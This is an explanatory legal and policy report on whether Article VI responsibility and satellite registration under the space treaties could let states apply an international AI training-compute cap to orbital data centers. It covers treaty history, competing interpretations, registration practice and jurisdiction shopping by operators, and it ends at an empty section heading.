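# State Responsibility and Registration of Space Objects as a Route for Applying AI Training Caps in Orbit

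## Orbital data centers, training caps and the treaties that govern satellites

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, carrying processors that do computing work for users on Earth or in space. A few small ones are already flying, and several large technology companies plan more. They matter for proposals to set an international limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model. On the ground, a government can enforce such a limit through its control over a data center's building and power supply. That approach doesn't work for a satellite, but a state is still responsible for it under treaties that governments negotiated in the 1960s and 1970s with different dangers in mind.

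### Computing in orbit

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) compares space data centers to Starlink internet satellites, but bigger and with AI chips inside. Thousands of Starlink satellites already orbit the Earth and pass data to one another. The startup Starcloud has flown a first example of a space data center, a satellite running one Nvidia H100, a processor that data centers on Earth use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of the engineering and costs. Planned constellations are much larger. SpaceX, for example, asked the US communications regulator in early 2026 for permission to operate up to a million data-center satellites.

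The main attraction of orbital data centers is sunlight. A satellite in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit follows the line between day and night, so its solar panels are almost always in sunlight. Forethought estimates that a panel there yields three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on the ground, and it needs no large batteries to get through the night. But launch costs about $1,500 per kilogram today. For one gigawatt of computing over five years, Forethought estimates that an ordinary grid-connected data center would cost $37.6 billion, while an orbital one would cost $48.2 billion if launch falls to $250 per kilogram and $35.0 billion at $100, with some allowance for lighter hardware. Whether orbital data centers can compete on cost therefore depends almost entirely on whether SpaceX can make its Starship rocket cheaply reusable. Unless AI itself makes a transformative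 leap, Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but finds it credible that much of the new capacity of the 2030s could go there.

The other attraction of orbit is avoiding permit problems on Earth, where new data centers can wait years for a grid connection and face growing local opposition. Leicht adds a motive that matters more for law. A town, province or country that controls a data center's access to power can make its owner obey, and a company that moves its chips to orbit escapes most of that control. Forethought likewise warns that AI developers might exploit unclear jurisdiction in space. In both analysts' view, then, escaping regulation is part of the business case for orbital data centers, and a limit on AI training would be another rule to escape.

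Operators of orbital data centers must keep launching satellites to stay in business, which gives regulators an opportunity to impose rules. Nobody can repair a dead chip in orbit, and Forethought assumes in its model that a fleet loses about 9% of its computing capacity each year and reaches the end of its life after five years. Leicht expects political leverage to concentrate at launch sites and the national agencies that license spaceflight and radio links, because new satellites have to go through them.

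### Training compute and the idea of a cap

Training produces an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on a large body of data. Running the finished model for users is called inference, which is what the Chinese constellation did with Qwen3. A rule about training would apply to very little in orbit today. Forethought thinks that slow links between satellites will probably confine orbital data centers to inference, at least early on, while Leicht assumes that training in orbit will be "fringe but doable" in the 2030s.

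Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers that computers use for quantities with a fractional part. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. Training compute is a total, more like the distance on an odometer.)

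There are two common ways to work out the figure. One starts from the model. For the usual kind of language model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens thus needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

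A training run on 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would use about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days if the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed. Ten thousand such chips would reach that total in ten days if they also achieved 40% of their peak speed.

A training cap forbids any training run above a set number on this scale, but an outsider cannot see a run's total. The model-based count requires the developer's own records, while the hardware-based count relies on things an inspector might be able to check, such as how many chips there are, how they are connected and how long they have been running. Drafters therefore often pair a cap with monitoring of large groups of chips. Small groups would take impractically long to reach the limit.

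No international training cap is in force, although draft agreements exist. If states adopted a cap, it would first bind the states themselves. Each would then have to pass and enforce domestic law covering the companies and machines within its jurisdiction, so the cap would reach only as far as those jurisdictions. Location usually makes it obvious which state has jurisdiction over a data center on the ground.

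### Whose law applies in orbit

A satellite's position in orbit does not place it in any country's territory. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating outer space by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means, so a country that fills an orbit with its satellites gains no title to that orbit. In 1976 eight equatorial countries claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory. A satellite in this orbit, high over the equator, moves in step with the Earth's rotation and so appears fixed in the sky. The claims never gained wide recognition, and the countries eventually dropped them.

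The treaties attach legal duties to the satellite and to the activity, much as the law of the sea attaches a ship on the high seas to the country whose flag it flies. Some writers nevertheless conclude that computing in orbit escapes the law. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary by Vishal Sharma, likens orbital processors to ghost ships beyond the reach of any audit or subpoena. Sharma is right that enforcement is difficult, since no inspector can board a satellite and no court can send a bailiff to seize one, but the legal duties still apply. Leicht, who worries just as much about losing physical access, accepts that satellites launched from American sites stay within the legal reach of the United States.

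Three treaties do most of this work.

The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies, and leaves jurisdiction and control over each satellite with the state that has entered it in its register. The Liability Convention of 1972 obliges a Launching State to pay compensation for damage that its space objects cause. "Space object" is the treaties' term for a thing launched into space, with its component parts and its launch vehicle. A Launching State is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975, requires a Launching State to enter its space objects in a national register and to send information about them to the United Nations. As UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* explains,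 registration became a means of identifying which states bear responsibility and liability for an object. (UNOOSA is the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which keeps the central register.)

| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | States parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | January 1967 | October 1967 | 118 |
| Liability Convention | March 1972 | September 1972 | 100 (January 2025) |
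| Registration Convention | January 1975 | September 1976 | 78 |

UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) put the totals at 116, 100 and 76 on January 1, 2025. Later that year, Latvia and Malaysia joined the Outer Space Treaty, and Ecuador and Malaysia joined the Registration Convention. Overheid.nl's *Convention on registration of objects launched into outer space*, part of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 78 states for the Registration Convention, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Luxembourg. Iran and Singapore have signed it but not ratified it. Britain has extended it to Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Gibraltar and several other territories, so moving to one of them does not take a company outside the convention.

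A country can join one of these treaties without joining the others. The Philippines has joined the Registration Convention but was still working through its domestic procedures for the Outer Space Treaty in April 2026, as its delegation reported in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Dozens of countries belong to none of the three. Most have little or no space industry, but an operator could choose one of them because it has no obligations under the treaties.

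Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty assigns the duty to supervise a private satellite to "the appropriate State Party", but the treaty doesn't define "appropriate". Sharma's commentary wrongly assigns this duty to the satellite's Launching State. A satellite can have several Launching States, for example when two governments commission it together and launch it from the territory of a third. Only one of them can be the state of registry, which keeps jurisdiction and control. The appropriate state may be the state of registry or a different country. Canada's delegation told the subcommittee in April that it may not be obvious which state is the appropriate one when a company operates in several jurisdictions.

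### Carrying a cap to orbit

Suppose a group of states agrees on a training cap, and a company based in one of them starts a training run above the limit on a cluster of satellites it operates. The company's home state must already authorize and supervise its activities in space, and if that state also registered the satellites, it has the legal power to order the run to stop. On this reasoning, the cap needs no new space law, provided that the existing duties cover what a satellite computes as well as where it flies and what it might hit.

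That would be convenient, because new space law is hard to negotiate. The United States told the same United Nations meeting that the existing framework works and that the fundamental issues of space activity require no further binding agreements. A training cap would also be a binding agreement, but it would be about AI, and its drafters could leave the space treaties unchanged.

The company could try to avoid the cap by setting up a subsidiary in a country outside it and having that country license and register the satellites. Leicht expects space companies to shop among jurisdictions for favorable terms and, in some cases, for distance from the US government. A company could also switch states after launch. Britain told the subcommittee that it sees more and more sales of orbiting satellites between owners in different countries, and that it had recently completed the transfer of one from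 Germany. Whether such a transfer would free a company from a cap depends on which duties stay with the old state and whether the new state has any reason to apply the cap.

A further complication is that a cap counts operations over a whole training run, whereas the treaties deal with individual objects. A run spread over a thousand linked satellites involves a thousand registrable objects, possibly on the registers of several states, and no single satellite need perform an unusual amount of computation.

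The wording of the treaties answers only some of these questions. Draft AI agreements show what a cap would require of states, and calculations can show whether satellites could train a model large enough to exceed one. Evidence of how governments treat satellites in practice comes from registration records, licenses, cases where operators chose a convenient state, and the few disputes over a state's failure to meet its duties.

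## What Article VI makes states answer for

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is 129 words long, and three of its provisions concern private companies. States bear "international responsibility" for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them on. They are also responsible for assuring that national activities conform to the Treaty. And the activities of non-governmental entities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". (The remaining sentence covers international organizations, which share responsibility with their member states.)

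A state incurs international responsibility when it breaks an obligation it owes to other states. It must then end the breach and repair the injury. Article VII separately covers liability for damage. Lee (2005), in *Liability Arising from Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty*, warned that lawyers' attention to Article VII had led them to overlook the practical effects of Article VI. Article VI matters more for a training cap because a satellite can help train a forbidden model without damaging anything.

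### The bargain of 1963

The wording of Article VI comes from a dispute between the Soviet Union, which wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow private companies too. The space lawyer Frans von der Dunk (2011), in *The Origins of Authorisation*, points out that the dispute was largely about principle. Hardly anyone expected private spaceflight soon, and when the United States did let business into satellite communications, it set up a government-driven monopoly, Comsat.

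In December 1963 the two sides settled on a formula that von der Dunk sums up as "private activity but public responsibility". Private companies could operate in space as long as some state answered for them. The UN General Assembly put this into a declaration of principles, and the 1967 treaty copied the passage almost word for word. The declaration gave supervision to "the State concerned", which plainly meant a state responsible for the activity. The treaty gives it instead to "the appropriate State Party", and this small change has caused trouble ever since.

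The text of Article VI came largely from the Soviet Union. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), by the law professor Jack Wright Nelson, quotes two NASA lawyers who followed the negotiations. By their account, the American draft had no comparable provision, and the US delegate accepted the Soviet one after asking for a single change, from "bodies corporate" to "entities". Nelson also quotes a Soviet textbook on space law, according to which allowing private space companies was each state's internal affair, but the state was entirely responsible for what those companies did.

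Later accounts differ on which side prevailed. Representative Brian Babin, opening the hearing recorded in the House Science Committee's *Regulating Space* (2017), said that the negotiators accepted the American position. Charles Stotler, in *Interpretation as Creation* (2025), observes that if Article VI makes private acts the state's own, the Soviet Union turned every American space company into a government enterprise for purposes of international responsibility. Whether it did so depends on how far Article VI departs from the ordinary law of state responsibility.

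### Private conduct in ordinary international law

Under the ordinary law of state responsibility, a state commits a breach when conduct that counts as its own violates one of its obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in articles it completed in 2001. The conduct of ministries, armies and courts counts as the state's. So does the conduct of private people acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and conduct that the state later adopts as its own. The conduct of a company acting on its own account ordinarily does not count as the state's, even if the company holds a government license.

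The International Court of Justice made this distinction in 1980, after militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran. It did not treat the initial attack as Iran's own act, because nobody had shown that the militants were acting for the state. Iran had still broken the law, because it owed the United States a duty to protect the embassy and had done nothing. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, the militants' conduct became Iran's as well.

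Iran's failure to protect the embassy illustrates a duty of due diligence. A state meets this duty if it makes reasonable efforts to prevent a result, even if the result happens anyway. A training cap would fit easily into this scheme on the ground, where each state would have to police its own data centers with reasonable care. However, a special rule in a treaty overrides the International Law Commission's articles, and most space lawyers think Article VI is such a rule.

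### Attribution or due diligence

The leading version of that view comes from Bin Cheng, a London professor of air and space law who called Article VI "almost revolutionary". As Stotler reconstructs it, Cheng's argument starts from the word "and" in the rule that states bear responsibility for national activities *and* for assuring that those activities conform to the Treaty. Many treaties have clauses obliging states to ensure that private people comply, and these normally create a duty of due diligence. If the drafters had wanted only that, Cheng reasoned, they would not have needed the words before the "and". Similarly, the mention of "non-governmental entities" would add nothing if "national activities" covered only what ordinary law already treats as state conduct. He concluded that a private space activity counts as the state's own conduct, and that the state breaks the law whenever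 the activity violates one of the state's international obligations.

Von der Dunk reads the clause the same way. General international law holds a state directly responsible for its own acts and only indirectly for those of private actors. He thinks Article VI removes that difference for space.

The main dissenter is Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat who published a book in 2010. He complained that Cheng and his followers rarely explained their method, and he applied the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which interpretation starts from ordinary meaning and context. He took "national activities" to mean activities of the nation, as "national appropriation" in Article II means appropriation by states. Article IX mentions a state's "nationals" separately, so the drafters had a different word for private persons. Other scholars cite the same passage to argue the opposite,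 that national activities are the activities of nationals. Schmeichel added that a treaty of broad principles is an unlikely place for a dramatic change in the law, and that the negotiators barely discussed the sentence. In his view, the ordinary rules determine which private acts are attributed to the state.

Steven Bartz, whose work Nelson describes, goes further. He argues that the duty to assure conformity covers only national activities, because the word "national" appears only in the first sentence of Article VI, so a state's duties for purely private activities are to authorize and supervise them. Nelson sees a large loophole, because the Treaty's substantive rules might not apply to private missions at all, and commercial providers account for 70% of launches.

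Stotler finds both readings defensible. Cheng's fits the text better, because the clause has two parallel parts joined by "and", and the clause's Soviet authorship also supports his reading.

Schmeichel's best evidence is that the negotiators were silent on this point, since governments seldom accept responsibility for everything their companies do without some debate. No international court has settled the question.

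The choice would matter a good deal for a training cap. Suppose a state has promised that no training run above the limit will take place under its authority. It licenses a cluster of satellites for inference only, requires the operator to keep logs and audits them every quarter. The operator falsifies the logs and finishes a run above the limit. On Cheng's reading, the run counts as the state's own, so the state has broken its promise however careful its auditors were. On the due-diligence reading, the state has not yet broken its promise if its checks were reasonable, but it must act once it learns of the run. An accusing state would also need less evidence on Cheng's reading, because it would have to prove the run but not the regulator's negligence, which is harder to see from abroad.

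Nelson expects the two readings to lead to similar results in practice. A state may not authorize a company to do what the Treaty forbids the state itself to do, and if it misses a violation, other states can accuse it of failing to supervise. His example is a weapons test on the Moon, which is so conspicuous that a regulator who missed it would look careless. But a forbidden training run might look from outside much like permitted inference, so a careful regulator could miss it, and the two readings would then lead to different results.

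Attribution makes a company's conduct the state's own, but it does not create an obligation for that conduct to breach. If a state has never joined the cap, a training run by one of its companies does not breach the cap, even if Article VI attributes the run to the state. Cheng's reading would make the cap stricter for its members without extending it to anyone else.

Article VI may also give companies some influence over the law. Stotler and Nelson both discuss the legal scholar Melissa Durkee's theory of "attributed lawmaking". If private missions count as national ones, a company may create state practice that shapes how lawyers read the treaties when it openly asserts a legal rule and acts on it while its government stays silent. Operators who trained models in orbit and announced that computing needs no authorization could thus strengthen their own case.

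### The seabed opinion of 2011

In February 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on a similar duty in the deep seabed, which, like outer space, no state owns. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine there only if a state sponsors it. Nauru had sponsored a mining company, worried that it could not afford to pay for the company's mistakes, and asked for clarity on what sponsoring states owe.

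The Law of the Sea Convention gives states the "responsibility to ensure" that the companies they sponsor follow the rules. The Chamber held that this is a duty of due diligence. A sponsoring state is not liable merely because its company breaks a rule, but it must do its utmost to make the company comply. A contract with the company is not enough, so the state has to pass laws, set up administrative controls and enforce them. The standard rises with the risk of the activity and can change as science and technology develop. It is the same for rich and poor states in most respects, because the Chamber feared that companies would otherwise turn to "sponsoring States of convenience".

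The opinion closely fits part of Article VI. "Assuring" that activities conform to a treaty is nearly the same wording as "ensuring" that they do, and continuing supervision is the kind of control the Chamber had in mind. But the seabed provisions lack the separate statement, on which Cheng relied, that states bear responsibility for the national activities themselves. The Outer Space Treaty also lacks the Law of the Sea Convention's express excuse for a state that has taken appropriate measures. A lawyer can therefore accept the whole opinion and still agree with Cheng.

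The opinion is more useful as a guide to what supervision would involve. By the Chamber's reasoning, checks that suffice for a television satellite might be too weak for a satellite that can train AI models, once states have agreed that such training is dangerous. A regulator that tracked the satellite's orbit and radio signals but never asked what its processors were doing would struggle to show that it had done its utmost. The opinion is not binding, and nobody has tested whether its reasoning extends to space.

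### Which activities are national

Applying either reading requires first deciding which activities belong to which state. Von der Dunk describes three theories. Some scholars count the activities of a state's nationals, including its companies. Others count activities for which the state is a Launching State, so that the same states bear both responsibility and liability. This second theory works badly when a satellite is sold in orbit. If the buyer's state had no part in the launch, it would not answer for what the buyer does with the satellite, although it is the state best placed to control the buyer.

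The remaining theory, which Cheng and von der Dunk both favor, bases responsibility on jurisdiction. A state answers for activities it has the legal power to control because they take place from its territory, its nationals conduct them, or they involve a satellite on its register, over which Article VIII gives it jurisdiction. Several states can be responsible for the same activity, but Cheng would excuse a state where another has a stronger claim to jurisdiction.

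State practice suggests that governments agree. Von der Dunk's *Scoping National Space Law* (2019) surveys the laws of 28 states, counting Hong Kong separately. Nearly all those with a general licensing law applied it both to activities from their territory and to their own nationals abroad. A 2013 General Assembly resolution recommends the same approach. Von der Dunk concludes that state practice is now almost uniform.

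For orbital computing, the practice looks less uniform than that. According to the survey, outside the launch sector France and South Africa mainly licensed their own nationals, and American communications licensing covered only activities from US territory. Only a few countries, including Russia, Ukraine and Argentina, expressly extended their rules to satellites on their registers. These laws also do not settle the argument between Cheng and Schmeichel, although Stotler counts them in Cheng's favor. A government would pass much the same licensing law whether it believed it owed only reasonable supervision or believed it was responsible for every private act.

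### Training from the ground

Article VI makes states responsible for activities "in outer space", but the Treaty does not define such activities. When a developer in Tokyo starts a training run on a cluster of satellites, one could describe the run as an activity in space or as an activity in Tokyo that uses machines in space.

Control from the ground is a weak reason to place an activity outside Article VI. As von der Dunk points out, people still conduct almost all space activities from Earth, apart from some parts of crewed flight. If Article VI excluded activities controlled from the ground, it would cover very little. He treats satellite communications as a space activity, and the General Assembly did the same for television broadcasting by satellite in 1982 and for remote sensing, the observation of Earth from space, in 1986. The 1986 principles include data processing in their definition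 of remote sensing activities. Neither resolution is binding, and the data in question are observations of Earth, but governments evidently thought Article VI covered more than flight paths and collisions.

A harder problem is that the developer may have no control over the satellites. Someone who makes a telephone call over a satellite link is not conducting a space activity in any ordinary sense, and a developer who rents orbital processors for a month is in a similar position. The operator, by contrast, powers, cools and links the processors and decides whose work they will accept, all aboard space objects. The most natural reading is that running the processors is the operator's activity in outer space, while the customer's part remains an activity on Earth. The distinction disappears if one company does both, as SpaceX may, since JURIST notes that it has merged with the AI developer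 xAI.

On that reading, the operator's state must supervise the computing, and the developer's state can apply the cap under its ordinary power over people and companies on its territory. If a run is split between the ground and orbit, Article VI would cover only the orbital part, even though a cap would count the whole run.

Some scholars see a more serious strain on the Treaty. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026), Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London argues that the Treaty's drafters designed the term "national activities" around a physical, state-centered idea of space activity. Orbital data centers move the storage and processing of data beyond any state's territory, although states closely guard their authority over data.

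### The appropriate State

The Treaty refers to "the appropriate State" in the singular, and scholars have variously proposed that this is the Launching State, the state most closely involved, or the state from whose territory the activity is mainly conducted. Von der Dunk finds that governments have avoided choosing among these. Every state with a licensing law has treated itself as the appropriate State.

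A company in Luxembourg might own a cluster of satellites that a Canadian company operates through a ground station in Chile. A Japanese developer might rent the satellites' processors to train a model.

| State | Connection | Case for being the appropriate State |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Home of the operator | Strong: it has authority over the company that controls the satellites |
| Chile | Site of the ground station | Fair: the commands leave from its territory, but it may know little about the computing |
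| Luxembourg | Home of the owner | Uncertain: owning a satellite may not amount to conducting an activity |
| Japan | Home of the customer | Weak under Article VI, though it can regulate the developer directly |

Owners are hard to classify because a wide definition includes people with little control. Von der Dunk mentions critics of British law who feared that even a bank financing a satellite would need a space license. Launching from abroad involves another country but does not necessarily change which state is responsible for oversight. For a company that does this, *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) assigns oversight to the state where the company is incorporated and liability for damage to the launching country.

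When several states have a claim to jurisdiction, the 2013 resolution recommends that each consider holding back if another is already exercising it, to spare operators duplicate requirements. This could leave a gap in enforcing a training cap. Chile might leave supervision to Canada while Canada licensed only the satellites' flight and radio links, so nobody would be supervising the training. Von der Dunk notes that other responsible states remain free to apply their own authorization and supervision, so a state participating in the cap would not have to defer to one that wasn't.

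Seabed law handles this problem better. If a company has one state's nationality but another state or its nationals effectively control it, both states must sponsor it. Article VI has no such rule, and even a company's nationality is disputable because it may depend on incorporation, headquarters, main place of business or shareholders. An operator using a subsidiary outside the cap could therefore argue that only the subsidiary's state was the appropriate state.

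### Montgomery's objection

All of this assumes that a state must supervise whatever its companies do in orbit. Laura Montgomery denies this in *Reopening the American Frontier* (2017), her testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Montgomery, who had managed the space law branch at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, opposed plans to regulate new private activities such as mining and satellite servicing.

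Her argument rests partly on the wording. Article VI does not forbid private operators to work in space, and it leaves "authorization", "continuing supervision" and "activities" undefined. She concludes that each country may decide what form authorization takes, how often to inspect and which activities need oversight at all. She told the senators that brushing one's teeth does not require a federal license just because it happens in orbit. If Congress has not decided that an activity such as playing the harp on the Moon needs supervision, she argued, then it needs none, and the United States still complies with the Treaty.

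Some treaties operate directly as law in US courts, while others bind private people only after Congress passes legislation. Montgomery puts Article VI in the second group, citing the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Medellín v. Texas*. In her view, until Congress legislates, no agency may refuse a company access to space on the basis of Article VI alone. By 2017 Congress had legislated on launch, reentry, remote sensing and satellite communications.

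Her opponents answer that the duty already exists. Joanne Gabrynowicz, a space law scholar, told Congress that the United States is internationally responsible for its private space actors, and that the Soviet Union accepted such actors on the condition that they be authorized and supervised. The satellite maker SSL told the Senate Commerce Committee that Article VI required immediate action from policymakers. The State Department checks launch applications against treaty obligations. According to a statement published by SpaceRef, if the department approves a payload that no agency will supervise, it allows an operation without the continuing supervision that Article VI requires.

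The Obama administration had proposed a remedy in 2016. As Dennis Burnett (2017) outlined it to the House Science Committee, anyone under American jurisdiction would need federal authorization to conduct a space mission, and the government would check each mission against the country's international obligations. Babin objected at the committee's hearing that this would give officials wide discretion without clear limits.

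Montgomery's account of what agencies may do under American law is well supported, but that law does not release the United States from its obligations to other countries. In *Medellín* itself, the Supreme Court held that an international judgment did not bind Texas courts, while accepting that it bound the United States internationally. Texas then executed the prisoner, and the International Court of Justice found the United States in breach. Montgomery's reading of Article VI is also narrower than that of the scholars who most want to limit state responsibility. Schmeichel would leave private acts to the ordinary rules of state responsibility, and Bartz would limit the state's duties to authorization and supervision, but neither would let a state stop supervising private missions.

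She is more persuasive about how much detail Article VI requires. It can hardly require a separate permit for every act aboard a spacecraft, and a government could reasonably authorize a mission as a whole. At the House hearing, Ami Bera, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked what continuing supervision means and how the government could enforce compliance after launch. The Treaty contains no answer to either question. A state could therefore license an orbital data center as a satellite, check its orbit, radio links and disposal, and claim to have met its duty without examining the computing. Other states would have trouble disproving that claim from Article VI alone, unless a separate agreement required governments to control the size of training runs.

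## What registration gives the registering state

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty obliges states to supervise private satellites, but a state that wants to halt a training run in orbit also needs legal power over the machines, which registration gives it. Under Article VIII, a state with a space object on its register "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object", and over any personnel, while the object is in outer space or on a celestial body. So a satellite in low orbit, which circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, stays under the same state's jurisdiction whichever country it passes over.

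Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for a state's powers to make rules for people, property and events, to hear cases about them, and to enforce the outcome, by force if necessary. *In Search of the Current Legal Status of the Registration* (Aoki, 2010) argues that a state of registry should hold all of these powers over its satellites, especially enforcement. *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999) takes "control" to mean the work of a ground command center, which steers the object and keeps it functioning. The space lawyer Bernhard Schmidt-Tedd, whose commentary Aoki cites, holds that control must rest on lawful jurisdiction, so a company does not gain a state's powers over a satellite just by being able to send it commands.

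Jakhu and Jasani (2017) read Article VIII as a duty as well as a right. If they are correct, a state cannot register a data center and then disclaim authority over it.

Registration gives a state what space lawyers call "quasi-territorial" jurisdiction over a satellite, meaning that the state applies its law aboard the object much as it would at home. The satellite does not become territory, or even gain a nationality of the kind that ships and aircraft have. On the usual view, this jurisdiction prevails over jurisdiction based only on a person's or company's nationality. A state of registry that forbids large training runs could therefore insist on the ban even if the operator's home state allows them. Some scholars reject this ranking and recognize only jurisdiction over persons in space.

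Under Article VIII, sending an object into space does not change who owns it or its component parts, so a company from one country can own a satellite that is under another country's jurisdiction.

### Who may register a satellite

The Outer Space Treaty refers to national registers without specifying who must keep them or who enters what. The Registration Convention, which the Federal Aviation Administration publishes in full, filled that gap. Its Article I defines the state of registry as a Launching State that carries the object on its register, so only a state that launched the object, procured the launch or provided the territory or facility can take on that role. According to *The New Space Age*, this rule has become customary law, which would make it binding on countries outside the Convention.

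The Convention does not say why only a Launching State may register a space object, but its design suggests a reason. It defines "Launching State" as the Liability Convention does, so someone whose property a satellite has damaged should be able to look up the satellite and find a state that owes compensation. This works for damage claims but is awkward for a training cap, because the state with the most influence over a data center's operator may have had no part in the launch and so be unable to register the satellites.

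"Procures" is the least certain word in the definition. When a private company buys a launch abroad, its government may have played no part. Aoki treats what makes a state a procuring state as unsettled. UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study based on interviews and questionnaires covering 46 countries and the European Space Agency (ESA), reports that some governments have resolved the doubt in their own laws by counting launches that their nationals carry out abroad. Officials from Spanish-speaking countries also told UNOOSA that the Spanish text of the Convention, which is equally authentic, uses *promueva* ("promotes") where the English has "procures".

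If there is only one Launching State, Article II requires it to register the object. If there are several, they must jointly decide which will do so, "bearing in mind" Article VIII. The Convention sets no criterion for the choice, no deadline and no procedure for breaking a deadlock, but it preserves any agreement among the Launching States about jurisdiction and control. Two governments could therefore put a satellite on one country's register and agree that the other would exercise some powers over it. A Launching State that had joined a training cap agreement could also refuse to let another country register a data center unless that country promised to apply the cap aboard.

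The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008), adopted in December 2007, advise the country of the launch site to contact the other possible Launching States if nobody has already settled which state will register each object. Each object should then go on the register of the state responsible for its operation under Article VI. This advice suits a training cap well, since it would give the same state the duty to supervise the satellite and the power over it. But it is only advice, and the resolution expressly disclaims any authority to interpret the Convention.

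As a rule of thumb, many governments in the UNOOSA study decide which state should register a satellite by looking for the one with its "hand on the joystick". One country had changed its law so that the test is who has authority over whoever holds the joystick. This second test is better for an orbital data center, because the important commands may have nothing to do with steering. Governments also consider who licensed the activity, who owns or financed the satellite, and who can supervise the operator. Countries with launch sites try to avoid registering foreign payloads, although some have reluctantly registered them to prevent an "orphan satellite". Several will not authorize a launch until a state has agreed to register the payload.

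The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who catalogs satellites, similarly observes in *Complications* that the owner's country usually registers a payload, though the United States occasionally and unsystematically registers foreign payloads it has launched. Finding the right country can take work. Ryan Guglietta of the US State Department, quoted in Payload, described missions with "10 multinational touches", from building the spacecraft to the launch site.

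### Registration without control

The state that registers a satellite may have little control over it. In 1997 and 1998, Chinese rockets launched several American-owned satellites for the Iridium telephone network, and China registered them. The UN register carries a note that Motorola, an American company, controls them. Aoki doubts whether a state of registry may unilaterally give up jurisdiction and control in this way. If states may do this, a government could register an orbital data center and add a note that a foreign company controls it.

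The Netherlands did the reverse in 2003 with two communications satellites that a Dutch company had acquired in orbit. It told the UN that it was neither a Launching State nor the state of registry, but that it bore responsibility for them under Article VI and had jurisdiction and control under Article VIII. The claim to jurisdiction and control does not fit the wording of Article VIII, which ties those powers to registration. According to the scholar Oliver Ribbelink, the Dutch reasoned that no state can accept responsibility for activities outside its jurisdiction. In 2009 the Netherlands set up a national register with a separate part for such satellites, and UNOOSA found that a few other countries keep similar "supplementary" registers.

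Aoki concludes from such cases that ownership is often a stronger link than registration in practice, and that a state of registry may lack the actual control needed to revoke a license or impose a penalty. A cap that relied on Article VIII alone would therefore assign some duties to governments that could not carry them out. The Dutch approach would help by reaching an operator's home state even when that state had no right to register the satellites. A country outside the cap could still dispute its legal basis, especially if that country was the state of registry.

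### What goes on the register

Each state decides what its register contains and how to maintain it. Some of the countries in UNOOSA's study use a simple spreadsheet, and one keeps its space objects in an annex to its aircraft register. The state of registry must then send the information listed in Article IV of the Convention to the UN Secretary-General "as soon as practicable". UNOOSA does not accept direct submissions from private entities as valid.

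| Required item | What it reveals about an orbital data center |
|---|---|
| Name of the Launching State or States | Which governments might have a claim to register it |
| Designator or registration number | Which object the entry describes |
| Date and territory or location of launch | Its age and where it left the Earth |
| Basic orbital parameters: nodal period (the time for one orbit), inclination (tilt to the equator), apogee and perigee (highest and lowest points) | Where to find it, and perhaps a hint of its power supply if the orbit is almost always sunlit |
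| General function | Its purpose, in as few words as the state chooses |

"General function" is the only item on Article IV's list that concerns a satellite's purpose. The list does not cover the satellite's owner, operator, processors, power supply, links to other satellites or computing capacity. A state could satisfy Article IV by describing a satellite with one AI chip and a satellite with hundreds in the same words, such as "data processing in orbit". It also does not have to report that a satellite has switched from running finished models to training new ones, because the only later notice the Convention requires is that an object is no longer in orbit.

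The 2007 resolution invites states to add useful information about a satellite's function and to report a change of function after the satellite comes under new supervision, but both steps are voluntary. Even a fuller entry would usually depend on unverified information from the operator. One government told UNOOSA that its registration authority could ask operators for clarification, but had no power to inspect or verify and was not responsible for the accuracy of what they submitted.

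States that join a training cap could make registration more informative without amending the Convention. Each state controls the contents of its own register, so they could agree to record the number and type of processors aboard every satellite, and Article IV allows them to send additional information to the UN. Amending the Convention would be slower and achieve less, because an amendment needs acceptance by a majority of the parties (40 of the present 78) and binds only those that accept it.

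Two other provisions might yield more information, but both are limited. Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty has states report the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of their space activities, which is broad enough to include computing, but only as far as is feasible and practicable. Article VI of the Registration Convention obliges countries with tracking equipment to help identify an object that has caused damage or may be "hazardous or deleterious". A government might argue that a satellite engaged in forbidden training is hazardous or deleterious, but the help would be limited to identifying the satellite and whose it is. Tracking stations cannot detect what a satellite's processors are calculating.

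### Software, data and other states' laws

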